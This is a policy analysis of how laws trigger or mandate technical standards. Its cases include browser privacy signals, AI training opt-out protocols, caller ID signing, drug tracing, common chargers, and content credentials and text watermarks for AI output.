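FERC told the industry to carry on with NIST's voluntary framework, and utilities used the parts that suited them. Control centres were already exchanging data through TASE.2, one of the five families of standards. In substations, most American utilities stayed with DNP3, an older protocol with its own published standard, rather than moving to the international standard. The lack of a rule probably did much less harm here than in New Jersey, since utilities had their own reasons to want equipment that works together.

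### Do Not Track

When a browser loads a page, it also sends requests to the companies whose adverts or measuring tools appear there. A company present on thousands of websites can use these requests to track a person across them. Do Not Track was a browser setting that added the line "DNT: 1" to every request, meaning that the user did not want to be tracked. It spared people from finding and repeating a separate opt-out for each advertising company. By the end of 2012 all the major browsers offered it.

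The header took almost no engineering, but it was hard to decide what a company should do when it received one. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, set up a working group to settle this. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting most data about people who sent the header. Advertising companies were more willing to stop using the data to choose adverts, but wanted to keep collecting it to count audiences, detect fraud and limit how often somebody saw the same advert. The members also disagreed about which companies counted as outsiders on a page and what "tracking" meant.

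In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default expressed Microsoft's choice, not the user's, and the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, told its members that they could ignore it. Roy Fielding, an editor of the specification, wrote a patch that made the widely used Apache web server ignore the signal from that browser. The argument about genuine choice had some merit, but advertisers also had a lot of money at stake. They would lose little if a few careful users switched the signal on, but receiving it from most browsers would undermine the business of targeting.

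Companies were not required to honour Do Not Track, a browser privacy signal. Congress considered bills but passed none. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but "we do not respond" was a lawful answer. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company for deception if it promised to honour the signal and then did not, so companies could avoid that legal risk by making no promise. Twitter honoured Do Not Track from 2012 until 2017.

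The advertising alliance promised at a White House event in February 2012 to respect a browser signal. It left the working group in September 2013, by which time a federal privacy law looked unlikely. The group continued and produced detailed drafts, but W3C closed it in January 2019 because too few companies had deployed the specification or planned to.

### Global Privacy Control

California's consumer privacy act took effect in 2020 and gave residents the right to stop businesses from selling their personal information. The state's Attorney General then wrote rules requiring businesses to treat a "global privacy control", such as a browser setting, as a valid opt-out request. The rules came into force in August 2020, when no such signal was widely used. That October, a group of researchers, publishers, browser makers and privacy organisations published one.

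Global Privacy Control is technically very close to its predecessor. The browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests, and websites can also read the setting through a script. Unlike its predecessor, however, it has legal force, and a company that ignores it can break the law. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case brought by Attorney General Rob Bonta. Bonta alleged that Sephora had let other companies track its customers in exchange for advertising and analytics services, that this counted as a sale of data, and that Sephora had not processed opt-outs sent through Global Privacy Control. Sephora had also failed to fix the problem within the 30 days the law then allowed.

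Global Privacy Control and Do Not Track differ in how their terms were defined as well as in penalties. The W3C group had to define tracking by agreement among companies whose income depended on the definition. Global Privacy Control's designers could take their definition from a statute, because the signal invokes a legal right to refuse the sale or sharing of data, and the legislature had already debated the scope of that right. Brave and DuckDuckGo send the signal by default, a practice that was contentious for Do Not Track in 2012.

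California's rule worked like a trigger clause at first, since a business could not honour a signal that nobody sent. But the companies with the duty did not control the trigger, because anyone could publish a signal and put it in a browser without the agreement of the retailers that received it. The 1998 copyright law, by contrast, needed the agreement of online services. A trigger clause is much safer when the people who want the duty can supply the missing technology themselves.

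When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Opt Me Out Act in October 2025, Chrome, Edge and Safari had no built-in setting for the opt-out signal, so most people needed an extension or a different browser to send it. The act requires browsers to include a setting from 1 January 2027. Congress did roughly the same for captions in 1990, when it required television makers to build in decoders.

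### Refusing AI training: the internet standards body

European copyright law gives legal force to an opt-out but doesn't specify which signal rightsholders should use to express it. Under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

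The usual tool is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the crawlers it admits and the pages they may fetch. It was made to control access, but a publisher may well want a crawler to fetch a page for a search engine and not for training. In January 2025 the IETF, the internet standards body, set up a group called AI Preferences to write a vocabulary for such choices and a way to attach it to content. The draft *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) lets a website refuse training by adding "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to its robots.txt file or to the response it sends with a page.

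The group expected to finish within the year. In September 2025 its chairs asked members for final comments, and several raised such basic objections that the group had to rethink its approach. The main objection, as IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains, was that AI is a technique rather than a purpose, so a preference against "AI" is a little like one against a programming language. Search engines use AI throughout their systems, and a publisher that refused it altogether might disappear from search results without meaning to. The group moved its target from August 2025 to August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

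One of the vocabulary's editors wrote in *LAION Round 2* (Kluwer Copyright Blog) that work on it had "largely stalled" by December 2025, and blamed deep divisions between the groups taking part. In March 2026 the chair reported that members had removed many of the contentious terms and that little happened between meetings (IETF minutes, 2026).

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) keeps only two categories in its draft of 19 August 2026. Training means using a work to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content, and search covers showing links and excerpts but not summaries. The draft has no category for a chatbot that looks up an article and answers from it. It opens with a warning that the text does not reflect consensus "in whole or part". Like Do Not Track, it leaves each recipient to choose whether to follow a preference,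 but it is intended for countries where a preference has legal effect as well as those where it has none.

### Four companies go first

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a simpler proposal to the IETF. A publisher would add a single entry to robots.txt to refuse AI training by all crawlers, instead of naming each one. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that Anthropic was already introducing the opt-out, that OpenAI promised to follow "in the coming months" and Google in 2027, and that Meta had made no commitment.

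The proposal has no official standing. Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and people submit more than a thousand each year. The working group's own draft already contains a similar mechanism, though existing crawlers could read the new entry sooner. Cooper thinks the lack of official standing may not matter, because support from the largest search and AI companies could make the entry a de facto standard.

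Four companies with a duty proposed a workable standard, which fits poorly with the theory that such companies will be slow to do so. The content of their proposal fits the theory better. Training was the category closest to agreement, and Cooper notes that the industry's attention had shifted to what models do with content after training. The proposal has an entry for training but none for search, although Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market and could have made "search: yes; AI training: no" easy to declare. Google will apply the training entry to some of the material that its Gemini chatbot retrieves for answers (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*), while Microsoft is offering separate choices for training and retrieval.

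Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, told reporters that backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process. Springer also objected that the draft treats silence as permission, whereas the working group's vocabulary records it as "unknown". According to Abu-Fadel, Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive noted that the four had not promised to avoid buying material from other companies' scrapers. That omission could matter more than the draft's wording, since a crawler that respects the entry achieves little if its owner can get the same article elsewhere.

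### The Commission's list

The European Commission is trying another route to agreement. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to follow robots.txt. They also promise to follow other protocols once a standards organisation has adopted them or they have been "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level. This second promise is therefore a trigger clause, and the developers who would have to act on a new protocol help decide whether there is general agreement.

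The European Commission consulted on a list of protocols for reserving rights until 9 January 2026 and planned to review the list at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. The Commission considered seven candidates. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* (2026) reported that a workshop on 2 June ended in disagreement and that the Commission postponed the second one. In July, the European Commission (2026) said the process was still under way. On 19 October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) described the position as "No agreed standard".

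The Disruptive Competition Project, which belongs to a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, rejects all seven candidates. Its best argument is that anyone can alter the metadata attached to individual files, and that web platforms routinely strip it out. This is true, though some of the association's own members run such platforms. The project also complains that the Commission left technology trade associations out of the workshops, but the developers who had signed the code were invited by default, so the industry was not excluded.

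Rightsholders do not agree on a protocol either. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, reports "strong disagreement" between them. Their needs differ, because a newspaper can post a notice on its own website, while a photograph travels from site to site and needs a notice that travels with it. CEPIC (2026) therefore wants the Commission to recognise the IPTC metadata that news and picture agencies have used for more than 20 years. French publishers developed a protocol called TDMRep, and the internet company Cloudflare launched its own set of signals in September 2025. One would expect differing needs to produce several formats, each with its own following, and refusal by AI developers cannot explain them all.

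To get around part of the problem, a study for the Commission proposes an EU registry where rightsholders would record their opt-outs along with a digital fingerprint of each work, so that developers could recognise copies that had lost their metadata. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* explains that the registry would not decide who owns a work and would operate alongside the existing protocols. It would help only if developers checked it, and the Commission would still need to decide whether to require them to.

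Unlike an online service under the 1998 copyright law, an AI developer cannot treat the lack of a standard as complete protection, because a court might find that some other notice was machine-readable and that the developer should have obeyed it. The higher regional court in Hamburg has held that automated systems must be able to act on a reservation of rights, but a ruling about one website's notice at one time does not produce a common vocabulary. More guidance may be slow to come. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, urged it not to answer the questions about AI training in its first case on generative AI and copyright, because nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on the Hungarian publisher's articles (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

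## 2008–2026: Dates and fallbacks for furniture, phone calls, medicines and chargers

A trigger clause lets whoever controls the standard decide when a duty starts. Legislators instead wrote the dates into the law for four other groups of products: children's goods and furniture, caller ID, prescription drugs and phone chargers. All four mandates led to standards that companies now use, though some took effect years late. The American caller ID law is especially useful because Congress set a firm date for networks that already had a specification and used a trigger clause for those that did not.

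### Cribs, toys and dressers

US law had long required the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household products, to rely on an industry's voluntary standard if that standard was adequate and most companies followed it. Congress reversed this for children's products in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of August 2008, which made the existing toy standard compulsory after 180 days. The standard came from ASTM International, a standards body whose committees include manufacturers, testing laboratories and consumer groups.

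The CPSC had to adopt or tighten each voluntary standard for cribs, high chairs and other durable baby products. It had to start within a year and then cover at least two kinds of product every six months. Manufacturers could not prevent a rule by failing to agree, since the agency would write one anyway, but they could strongly influence the rule's text by producing a good voluntary standard.

The first two rules, for bath seats and baby walkers, came out in June 2010, somewhat behind schedule. The crib rule followed in December and applied to manufacturers and retailers from 28 June 2011, almost three years after the act. It barred retailers from selling old stock, including drop-side cribs, which had killed infants.

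This scheme did not cover dressers, which kill children by tipping over when a child climbs the drawers. The CPSC began work on a stability rule in 2017 and published it on 25 November 2022. Furniture makers asked a court to review the rule and suspend its May 2023 start date. According to Woodworking Network's *Its official tipover rule now final*, their trade association also worked with parents and safety advocates to pass the STURDY Act. A 2022 amendment required the CPSC to adopt the industry's revised standard instead, provided that standard met criteria in the bill.

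Those criteria required the standard to protect children up to 72 months of age, with tests that accounted for carpet, loaded drawers, several drawers open at once and the force of a climbing child. According to Bureau Veritas' *Implementation of the STURDY Act* (2023), an eligible standard had to appear within 60 days of the act, and the CPSC then had 90 days from approving it to issue a rule. If no standard qualified, the CPSC had to write its own.

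President Biden signed the act on 29 December 2022, according to Home News Now's *CPSC* (2023). ASTM published its revision in February, and the CPSC (2023) approved it on 19 April. The rule took effect on 1 September, about eight months after the signing, and replaced the agency's own version before that version had applied.

In the threat formula, p was close to 1, because the agency had already finished the rule that would apply if the industry standard fell short. Only the lawsuit might have stopped that rule. This fallback was much stronger than the FCC's reserve power over V-chip ratings, which would have started with an advisory committee. But the eight months covered only finishing and adopting the standard, because ASTM was revising one that had existed for more than twenty years.

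The new rule covers only units made after 1 September 2023 that are at least 27 inches high and weigh at least 30 pounds, among other conditions in CPSC's *Clothing Storage Units*. Families keep dressers for decades, so many will go on using ones that would fail the test.

### How a phone call gets its signature

Caller ID is the closest parallel to signed metadata. The number that appears on a ringing phone comes from the caller's side of the network, and internet calling has made it easy to send a false one, a practice called spoofing. The STIR/SHAKEN standards let phone companies sign the number, much as content credentials let a camera or an image generator sign a picture.

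The IETF developed the STIR protocols, which phone companies could use in different ways. ATIS, a telecommunications standards body, therefore worked with an industry forum on SHAKEN, which sets out one way for all of them. In 2018 the industry created an authority, STI-GA, to decide who may sign calls, according to its own *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026). The technical standards and the authority were both in place before Congress acted.

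The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, describes how the system works on an ordinary call:

1. The caller's phone company checks what it knows about the customer and the customer's right to use the number.
2. It creates a small digital token containing the number, its own name and a grade for how much it knows, and signs the token cryptographically.
3. It puts the token in the message that sets up the call, together with the address of a public key for checking the signature.
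4. The recipient's phone company uses the key to check the token. It can then use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

The grade, called an attestation, has three levels.

- An A, or full attestation, means that the company put the call onto the network, can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- With a B, or partial attestation, the company put the call onto the network and can identify the customer but has not verified the link to the number.
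- A C, or gateway attestation, usually means that the company has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call arrived from abroad. A company also uses it when it cannot meet the conditions for an A or a B.

If a bank calls from a number that its own phone company assigned to it, the company can give the call an A. If the bank got the number from a different company, the one carrying the call would normally give it a B, although the bank is just as honest. The signature shows which company vouched for the call and whether anybody altered the token on the way, but not whether the company told the truth.

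### A fixed date for newer networks

In December 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which named STIR/SHAKEN and told the FCC to make phone companies use it by 30 June 2021. The requirement applied to the parts of their networks that run on internet protocol (IP), the technology that carries internet traffic. The FCC had already pressed the largest companies to adopt the system voluntarily by the end of 2019 and proposed to require it if they did not.

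The act let the FCC postpone the date for companies that would suffer undue hardship. The agency gave small companies two more years, then cut that to one year for those without their own network facilities, because it found that such companies were a likely source of illegal robocalls. It refused both companies that asked for an individual extension. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) listed only two hardship categories still in force: companies unable to obtain the credentials for signing, and small companies whose calls start on a satellite link. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to abolish the first because, in its view, none of the companies claiming it had shown that they needed it.

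TNS (2025), a company that analyses calls for carriers, found that 84% of call traffic between seven leading American providers in the first half of 2025 was signed and verified. Smaller providers lag well behind, according to TNS research reported in The Record's *AI robocall scams rise as small carriers lag on anti-spoofing rules*.

Across a broader range of companies, just over half of calls still have a signature when they arrive. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports a share of 54.8%, the highest since the software company began publishing the data in 2021. The share was 38.0% eleven months earlier, an 18-month low, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). Much of the recent rise came in July 2026.

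These figures describe calls that TransNexus's customers received, not all American calls, and TransNexus sells tools for signing calls. The percentages it reports for the three attestation levels in August add up to only 47.5%, so the total may be less exact than it looks. Even so, five years after the deadline, a large proportion of calls reached these customers without a signature, either because they were never signed or because the signature was lost on the way.

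### No date for older networks

A signature travels in a part of the call set-up message that exists only on IP networks, and the signalling system in older telephone equipment has no place for it. If a call crosses any older network, the signature is lost and is not restored when the call returns to an IP network. One company can therefore sign its calls and another can check for signatures, both complying with the law, without the second ever receiving a signature from the first.

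Some of this may be deliberate. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects that certain companies send calls over older equipment to hide that they signed them. The motive is plausible, because a signature helps investigators trace an illegal call.

Congress had foreseen the gap. The TRACED Act required companies to take "reasonable measures" to authenticate calls on older networks too, by the same date in June 2021. But a trigger clause gave companies that relied materially on such a network a delay until a suitable protocol had been developed and was "reasonably available". Under FCC rules from 2020, a company could meet its duty in the meantime by moving to IP or by taking part in industry efforts to develop a solution, even though completing the standard would cost it money.

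ATIS approved one standard in July 2021 and the current version of a second in August 2022. Under the first, the caller's phone company posts the signed token on an internet server, and a company further along the route collects it. The second carries the information through the older network itself, but each pair of companies that exchange calls must first agree to trust each other. A third standard, approved in December 2024, also uses a server, but it works only if every company on the route that connects over older equipment has adopted it.

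None of these approvals automatically ended the delay. In 2020 the FCC had said that significant industry consensus was an important condition for treating a solution as effective, so companies could support publishing a standard and still deny that it was ready to be mandatory. FERC had relied on the same distinction in its decision on the smart-grid standards.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) proposed to find that the first two standards were available and effective, and to end the delay. It also asked whether some companies were withholding consensus out of "a desire to avoid having to invest in implementing a framework". The proposal would have given companies two years to adopt one of the standards or finish moving to IP, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*.

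Immature technology does not fully explain the delay. By early 2023, TransNexus knew of about 50 companies using the server method, and Wabash Communications, a small company, had told the FCC in 2021 that the method had worked very well for over a year. Vendors quoted prices of roughly $1,000 to $40,000 for the device some networks would need, but the largest companies could pay far more. USTelecom, a trade association, said one member might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars because it might need new equipment at nearly every older switch.

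Opponents also argue that companies should spend the money on replacing old networks instead of patching them. The objection is reasonable, and the FCC agrees that a complete move to IP would be the best solution. AT&T was still making this argument in March 2026, when *AT&T Says Robocall Call ID Fixes Must Focus On IP Networks* (Dreid, 2026) reported that the company opposed any new rule for older networks. But without a date for finishing the move, a company can repeat the objection every year. Two industry groups, INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance, asked for a firm upgrade deadline, according to the National Law Review. The FCC said in its 2025 proposal that such a deadline was outside the scope of the proceeding.

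The two halves of the TRACED Act are unusually comparable because they share an industry, a regulator and a nominal deadline. Most large companies adopted the existing specification for newer networks within a few years. Older networks had no specification at first, and four years after the deadline the FCC was still consulting on a compulsory date, although the industry had by then produced three standards. The comparison is imperfect because older networks are harder to equip and likely to be retired sooner, but it suggests that publishing a standard is not enough if the law leaves room to argue about whether it is available.

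### Signatures on false numbers

Signing more calls will not help much if companies sign false ones. In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given an A, the highest attestation level, to 3,978 robocalls that used spoofed numbers and played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that it had the right to use the numbers. The signatures were technically valid, but they showed only that Lingo had vouched for the calls.

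Other cases suggest that this problem is common. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. TNS told the FCC that certain leading carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave one to 57%. An invalid number should never receive an A, so the TNS figures are fairly direct evidence of careless or dishonest signing.

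Calls with an A are still less likely to be robocalls. In TransNexus's August 2026 data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. But many more calls had an A, and by these figures those calls accounted for around two-fifths of all signed robocalls. A phone company that trusted every A would let those robocalls through.

Honest companies can get the grade wrong too. A customer may buy its numbers from one company and its calling service from another, or buy service through a chain of resellers, so the company that signs the call may not know who is making it. In its 2026 proposal, the FCC names unclear criteria as the primary cause of improper attestations in one passage, and dishonest phone companies as the main driver in the next. These causes need different remedies. Clearer criteria would help a company that is trying to comply, but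 a company that earns money from a robocaller has a reason to give an A however clear the criteria are.

The FCC therefore proposed to write the three levels into its own rules, specify what a company must do to justify each, and make the company that deals directly with the caller choose the level. ATIS had warned the agency, in a discussion of older networks, that "standards are not a proxy for regulations". The signing standard, for example, defined an A in a few lines that companies could interpret generously, and an agency needs more detail than that to punish a false A.

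The FCC can also cut a phone company off from the American network by removing it from a public database. Since 2021 companies have had to file their precautions against robocalls there, and a phone company may accept calls directly only from companies listed. The database held more than 11,000 filings in July 2026. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) proposed tighter entry rules to stop removed companies from coming back. The industry authority can also withdraw a company's right to sign calls, and STI-GA reported that many companies gained or lost authorisation in 2025 after FCC orders.

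### Tracing medicines

Congress gave drug companies far longer to comply than phone companies. Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 27 November 2013, manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies had ten years to build an electronic system for tracing prescription medicines to detect counterfeit or stolen packages.

The act divided the work into stages. From 2015, sellers had to pass on records for each batch, which could be on paper. Manufacturers had until November 2017 to put a unique serial number on every package, in a barcode that also holds the product code, batch number and expiry date. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, waited another year to enforce that deadline. By 27 November 2023, companies had to exchange the information electronically for each package.

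Congress required a data format from a widely recognised international standards body, but did not name one. The industry chose EPCIS, a format from GS1, the organisation behind supermarket barcodes. GS1 had first published it in 2007, six years before the act. An EPCIS file records what happened to an item, when, where and why. For example, when a wholesaler ships a case of medicine, it sends the pharmacy a file listing the serial number of each package inside, which the pharmacy can check against the packages it receives.

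Even with a standard format, each company had to connect its system to those of its trading partners, and the files had to match the goods. If a wholesaler's file is missing or wrong, a pharmacy may be unable to lawfully sell good medicine that it has in stock. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) describes tracing by package as a persistent difficulty across the industry, especially for smaller pharmacies with less money for new systems.

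In August 2023 the FDA announced that it would not enforce the main requirements for a year after the November deadline. FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions* (2024) calls this a "stabilization period", meant to give companies time to fix and mature their systems. In June 2024 the agency exempted small pharmacies until November 2026. Other companies that expected to miss the new November 2024 date had to apply for a waiver, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA grants small dispensers more time but nobody else*. But that October the FDA gave more time to companies that had set up connections with their partners or were doing so. Manufacturers had until May 2025, wholesalers until August 2025 and larger pharmacies until November 2025.

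The deadline for small pharmacies moved again on 6 August 2026, to 27 November 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* explains that the exemption is automatic and covers only certain requirements. It applies to a pharmacy whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. The FDA is using the time to study whether package-level tracing is feasible for these businesses, and in *Exemptions under Drug Supply Chain Security Act* it asked them to complete a survey by 22 September 2026. In the 2013 act, Congress had asked for this assessment before the original deadline.

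The last companies will therefore have had at least fourteen years to comply, with a suitable data format available throughout. The FDA had little choice but to postpone enforcement in 2023, because strict enforcement might have left patients without medicines. But the postponement made the deadline less credible and gave companies that expected more delays a reason to put off spending. It also penalised companies that were ready on time, since they could not exchange data with unprepared partners. The FDA at least kept pressure on the companies that handle most of the supply by ending the exemptions for larger companies first.

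### One charger for Europe

In June 2009, after a European commissioner threatened legislation, ten companies including Apple, Nokia and Samsung signed a voluntary agreement to make phones that could connect to a computer work with a common charger. The charger would use micro-USB, a connector that already existed. Over the following years, the number of charger types on the European market fell from about 30 to three.

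The agreement left out tablets, cameras and other devices, and it set no common method for fast charging. It also let a company comply by offering an adaptor, so Apple could keep its own connector. The agreement expired in 2014. By 2018 about half the chargers sold with phones in the EU used micro-USB, 29% used the newer USB-C and 21% used Apple's Lightning. Manufacturers proposed a replacement agreement that year, but the European Commission considered it inadequate because it still allowed proprietary connectors.

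This is close to what Segerson and Miceli's model predicts for a moderate threat. The companies reached an agreement, but it required little of the company with the most to lose. The agreement still removed most of the variety in chargers, and after that a law requiring a single connector for everybody may not have been worth passing.

The EU passed a common charger law in 2022. The European Commission's *EU common charger rules* (2024) gives 28 December 2024 as the start date for phones, tablets, cameras, headphones and several other kinds of device, and 28 April 2026 for laptops. Devices that charge by cable must have a USB-C socket. Those that need more than 15 watts must also support USB Power Delivery, a common way for a charger and device to agree on how much power to send. The European Commission's *Market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging*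 (2026) lists five requirements, including these two and a label for buyers.

This departed from the New Approach, under which the law states a goal and manufacturers may choose how to meet it. Apple objected that a compulsory connector would hold back innovation. The EU responded by letting the Commission update the technical references without a new directive, which the Commission did in 2023, before the duty began. The requirement covers only devices that can charge by cable, according to the Commission's guidance on the directive, so a phone that charged only wirelessly would not need a USB-C socket.

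Apple switched its new phones to USB-C in September 2023, fifteen months before the deadline, and stopped selling its remaining Lightning models in the EU when the rule took effect. Most other phone makers had already adopted USB-C for their own reasons, so not all the USB-C sockets now in use are a result of the law. The Commission forecasts that consumers will save about €250 million a year on unnecessary chargers, but people who already own several may save little.

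USB-C was clearly ready, since it had been available since 2014 and Apple had used it in laptops from 2015, but micro-USB had also been ready in 2009. The main difference for Apple was that it could satisfy the agreement with an adaptor, whereas under the directive it could not put a new phone with a Lightning socket on sale.

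## 2019–2025: Signed metadata and watermarks before the law required them

As with captions and USB-C, companies had a common specification for signed image and video metadata before any law required it. Adobe began promoting the idea in 2019 with the New York Times and Twitter. In 2021 six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began working together to write a single format, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Their group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), now lists hundreds of members, including Intel, Sony, Nikon and the Associated Press. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on its steering committee. Twitter was a member until Elon Musk bought the company.

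The coalition calls its format Content Credentials and lets anyone use it without paying royalties. It also took the specification to ISO, where it was still draft 22144 in early 2025. Companies probably found it easier to agree on the format because joining the coalition did not oblige them to use it.

### What a content credential contains

C2PA describes what happens when someone takes a photograph with a camera that supports the format:

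1. The camera writes a set of statements, called assertions, such as its model and the time and place of the picture. An image generator would state instead that AI made the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anything in the picture changes, and adds this to the assertions.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private cryptographic key.
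4. It bundles the assertions, claim and signature into a record called a manifest, and usually embeds the manifest in the image file.

A viewer's software then recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If somebody has altered the picture, the two won't match. The software also checks the signature, which won't verify if somebody has rewritten the manifest. Finally, it looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

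An editing program that supports the format adds a new manifest and keeps the old one. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), a user generates a picture of a caterpillar and then adds a Santa hat, and the credential records both steps. However, the edited file does not usually contain the original picture, so later viewers cannot recheck the old hash. They have to rely on the result the editing program recorded when it opened the original and checked the hash.

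As with a signed phone call, a valid signature shows who vouched for the information but not whether it is true. For example, a camera will sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen. The format doesn't require the photographer's name, which protects people such as those who film the police but also limits what a viewer can learn.

### How the record gets lost

A screenshot copies the visible picture into a new file without the manifest. Resizing or recompressing an image changes its data, so the hash no longer matches, and social media platforms routinely recompress uploads. Software that does not support the format may also drop the manifest. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists all of these as ways the company's images lose their credentials.

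Someone who wants to deceive can also delete the metadata. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that deterring this would require people to treat a missing credential as suspicious. That would be fair only if nearly all genuine content had credentials too. In its own explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without them. Until most cameras and editing programs support the format, viewers can infer very little from a missing credential.

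### A watermark in text

People copy text without copying any file, so metadata is little use for it. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text hides a mark in the choice of words instead. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random in line with those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes only the random pick. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain how:

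1. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a seed for a random number generator.
2. It uses the seed to give each possible next token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament. The scores look random to anyone without the key, and the same word gets new scores in a new context.
3. It draws candidates using the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. Two rounds need four candidates, and three rounds need eight.
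4. It pairs off the candidates. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, with ties decided at random, and the final winner becomes the next token.

Here is an invented example with two rounds. After "The soup was", a model gives "hot" a probability of 50%, "good" 30% and "salty" 20%. The key produces these scores:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 0 | 1 |
| good | 1 | 0 |
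| salty | 1 | 1 |

The software draws "hot", "good", "hot" and "salty". In the first round "good" beats one "hot" and "salty" beats the other. In the second, "salty" beats "good", so the model writes "salty", whose scores average 1.

The detector needs the key but not the language model. It recomputes the scores of every token in a passage and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, because the key has no connection with the words a person chose. Marked text should average higher, and the detector reports a watermark if the average passes a threshold. A single word is not enough evidence, since "salty" would score 1 in both rounds under a quarter of all keys, but over hundreds of words even a small excess is unlikely to arise by chance.

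Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. Actually running a tournament of that size would require more than a billion candidates, but the software can calculate the final odds directly from the model's probabilities.

The watermark doesn't have to make the writing worse, because "salty" still comes up 20% of the time when averaged over all possible keys. Google compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those ratings might miss subtle changes, but people who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side showed no clear preference either.

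### Why code is hard to mark

The tournament can favour one word over another only if the candidates differ. Let c be the chance that two draws produce the same word. If they do, the winner has a first-round score of 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner has a score of 1 unless both words have 0, which is three times in four. The average first-round score is therefore

0.5c + 0.75(1 − c) = 0.75 − 0.25c.

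If ten words are equally likely, c is 0.1 and the average is 0.725. If the model is 98% sure of the next token, c is about 0.96 and the average is 0.51, almost the same as for unmarked text.

In computer code, the rules of the language and the names already in the program often leave only one sensible next token, so there is little room for a watermark. Short factual answers have the same problem. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested SynthID-Text on two open models in *Watermarks Without Verification*. Detection of code was barely better than chance, and at least a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, so the signal could weaken as models improve.

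Rewriting also weakens the mark, because it changes both the words and the contexts that determine their scores. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, generated five marked texts and had another model paraphrase and summarise each one. The detector recognised four of the five originals and none of the ten rewritten versions. The test was very small, and the four originals passed narrowly, scoring 0.520 to 0.527 against a threshold of 0.52. It is also weak evidence about longer passages, which are easier to detect.

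### Image watermarks and lost records

An image offers much more room for a hidden signal. In a typical system, one neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels to encode a string of bits, and another reads the bits back. The mark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot. It usually holds too little data for a whole manifest, but it can hold an identifier that software can use to look up a stored copy online. Software can also find the manifest using a fingerprint of the kind Content ID uses, which doesn't alter the image.

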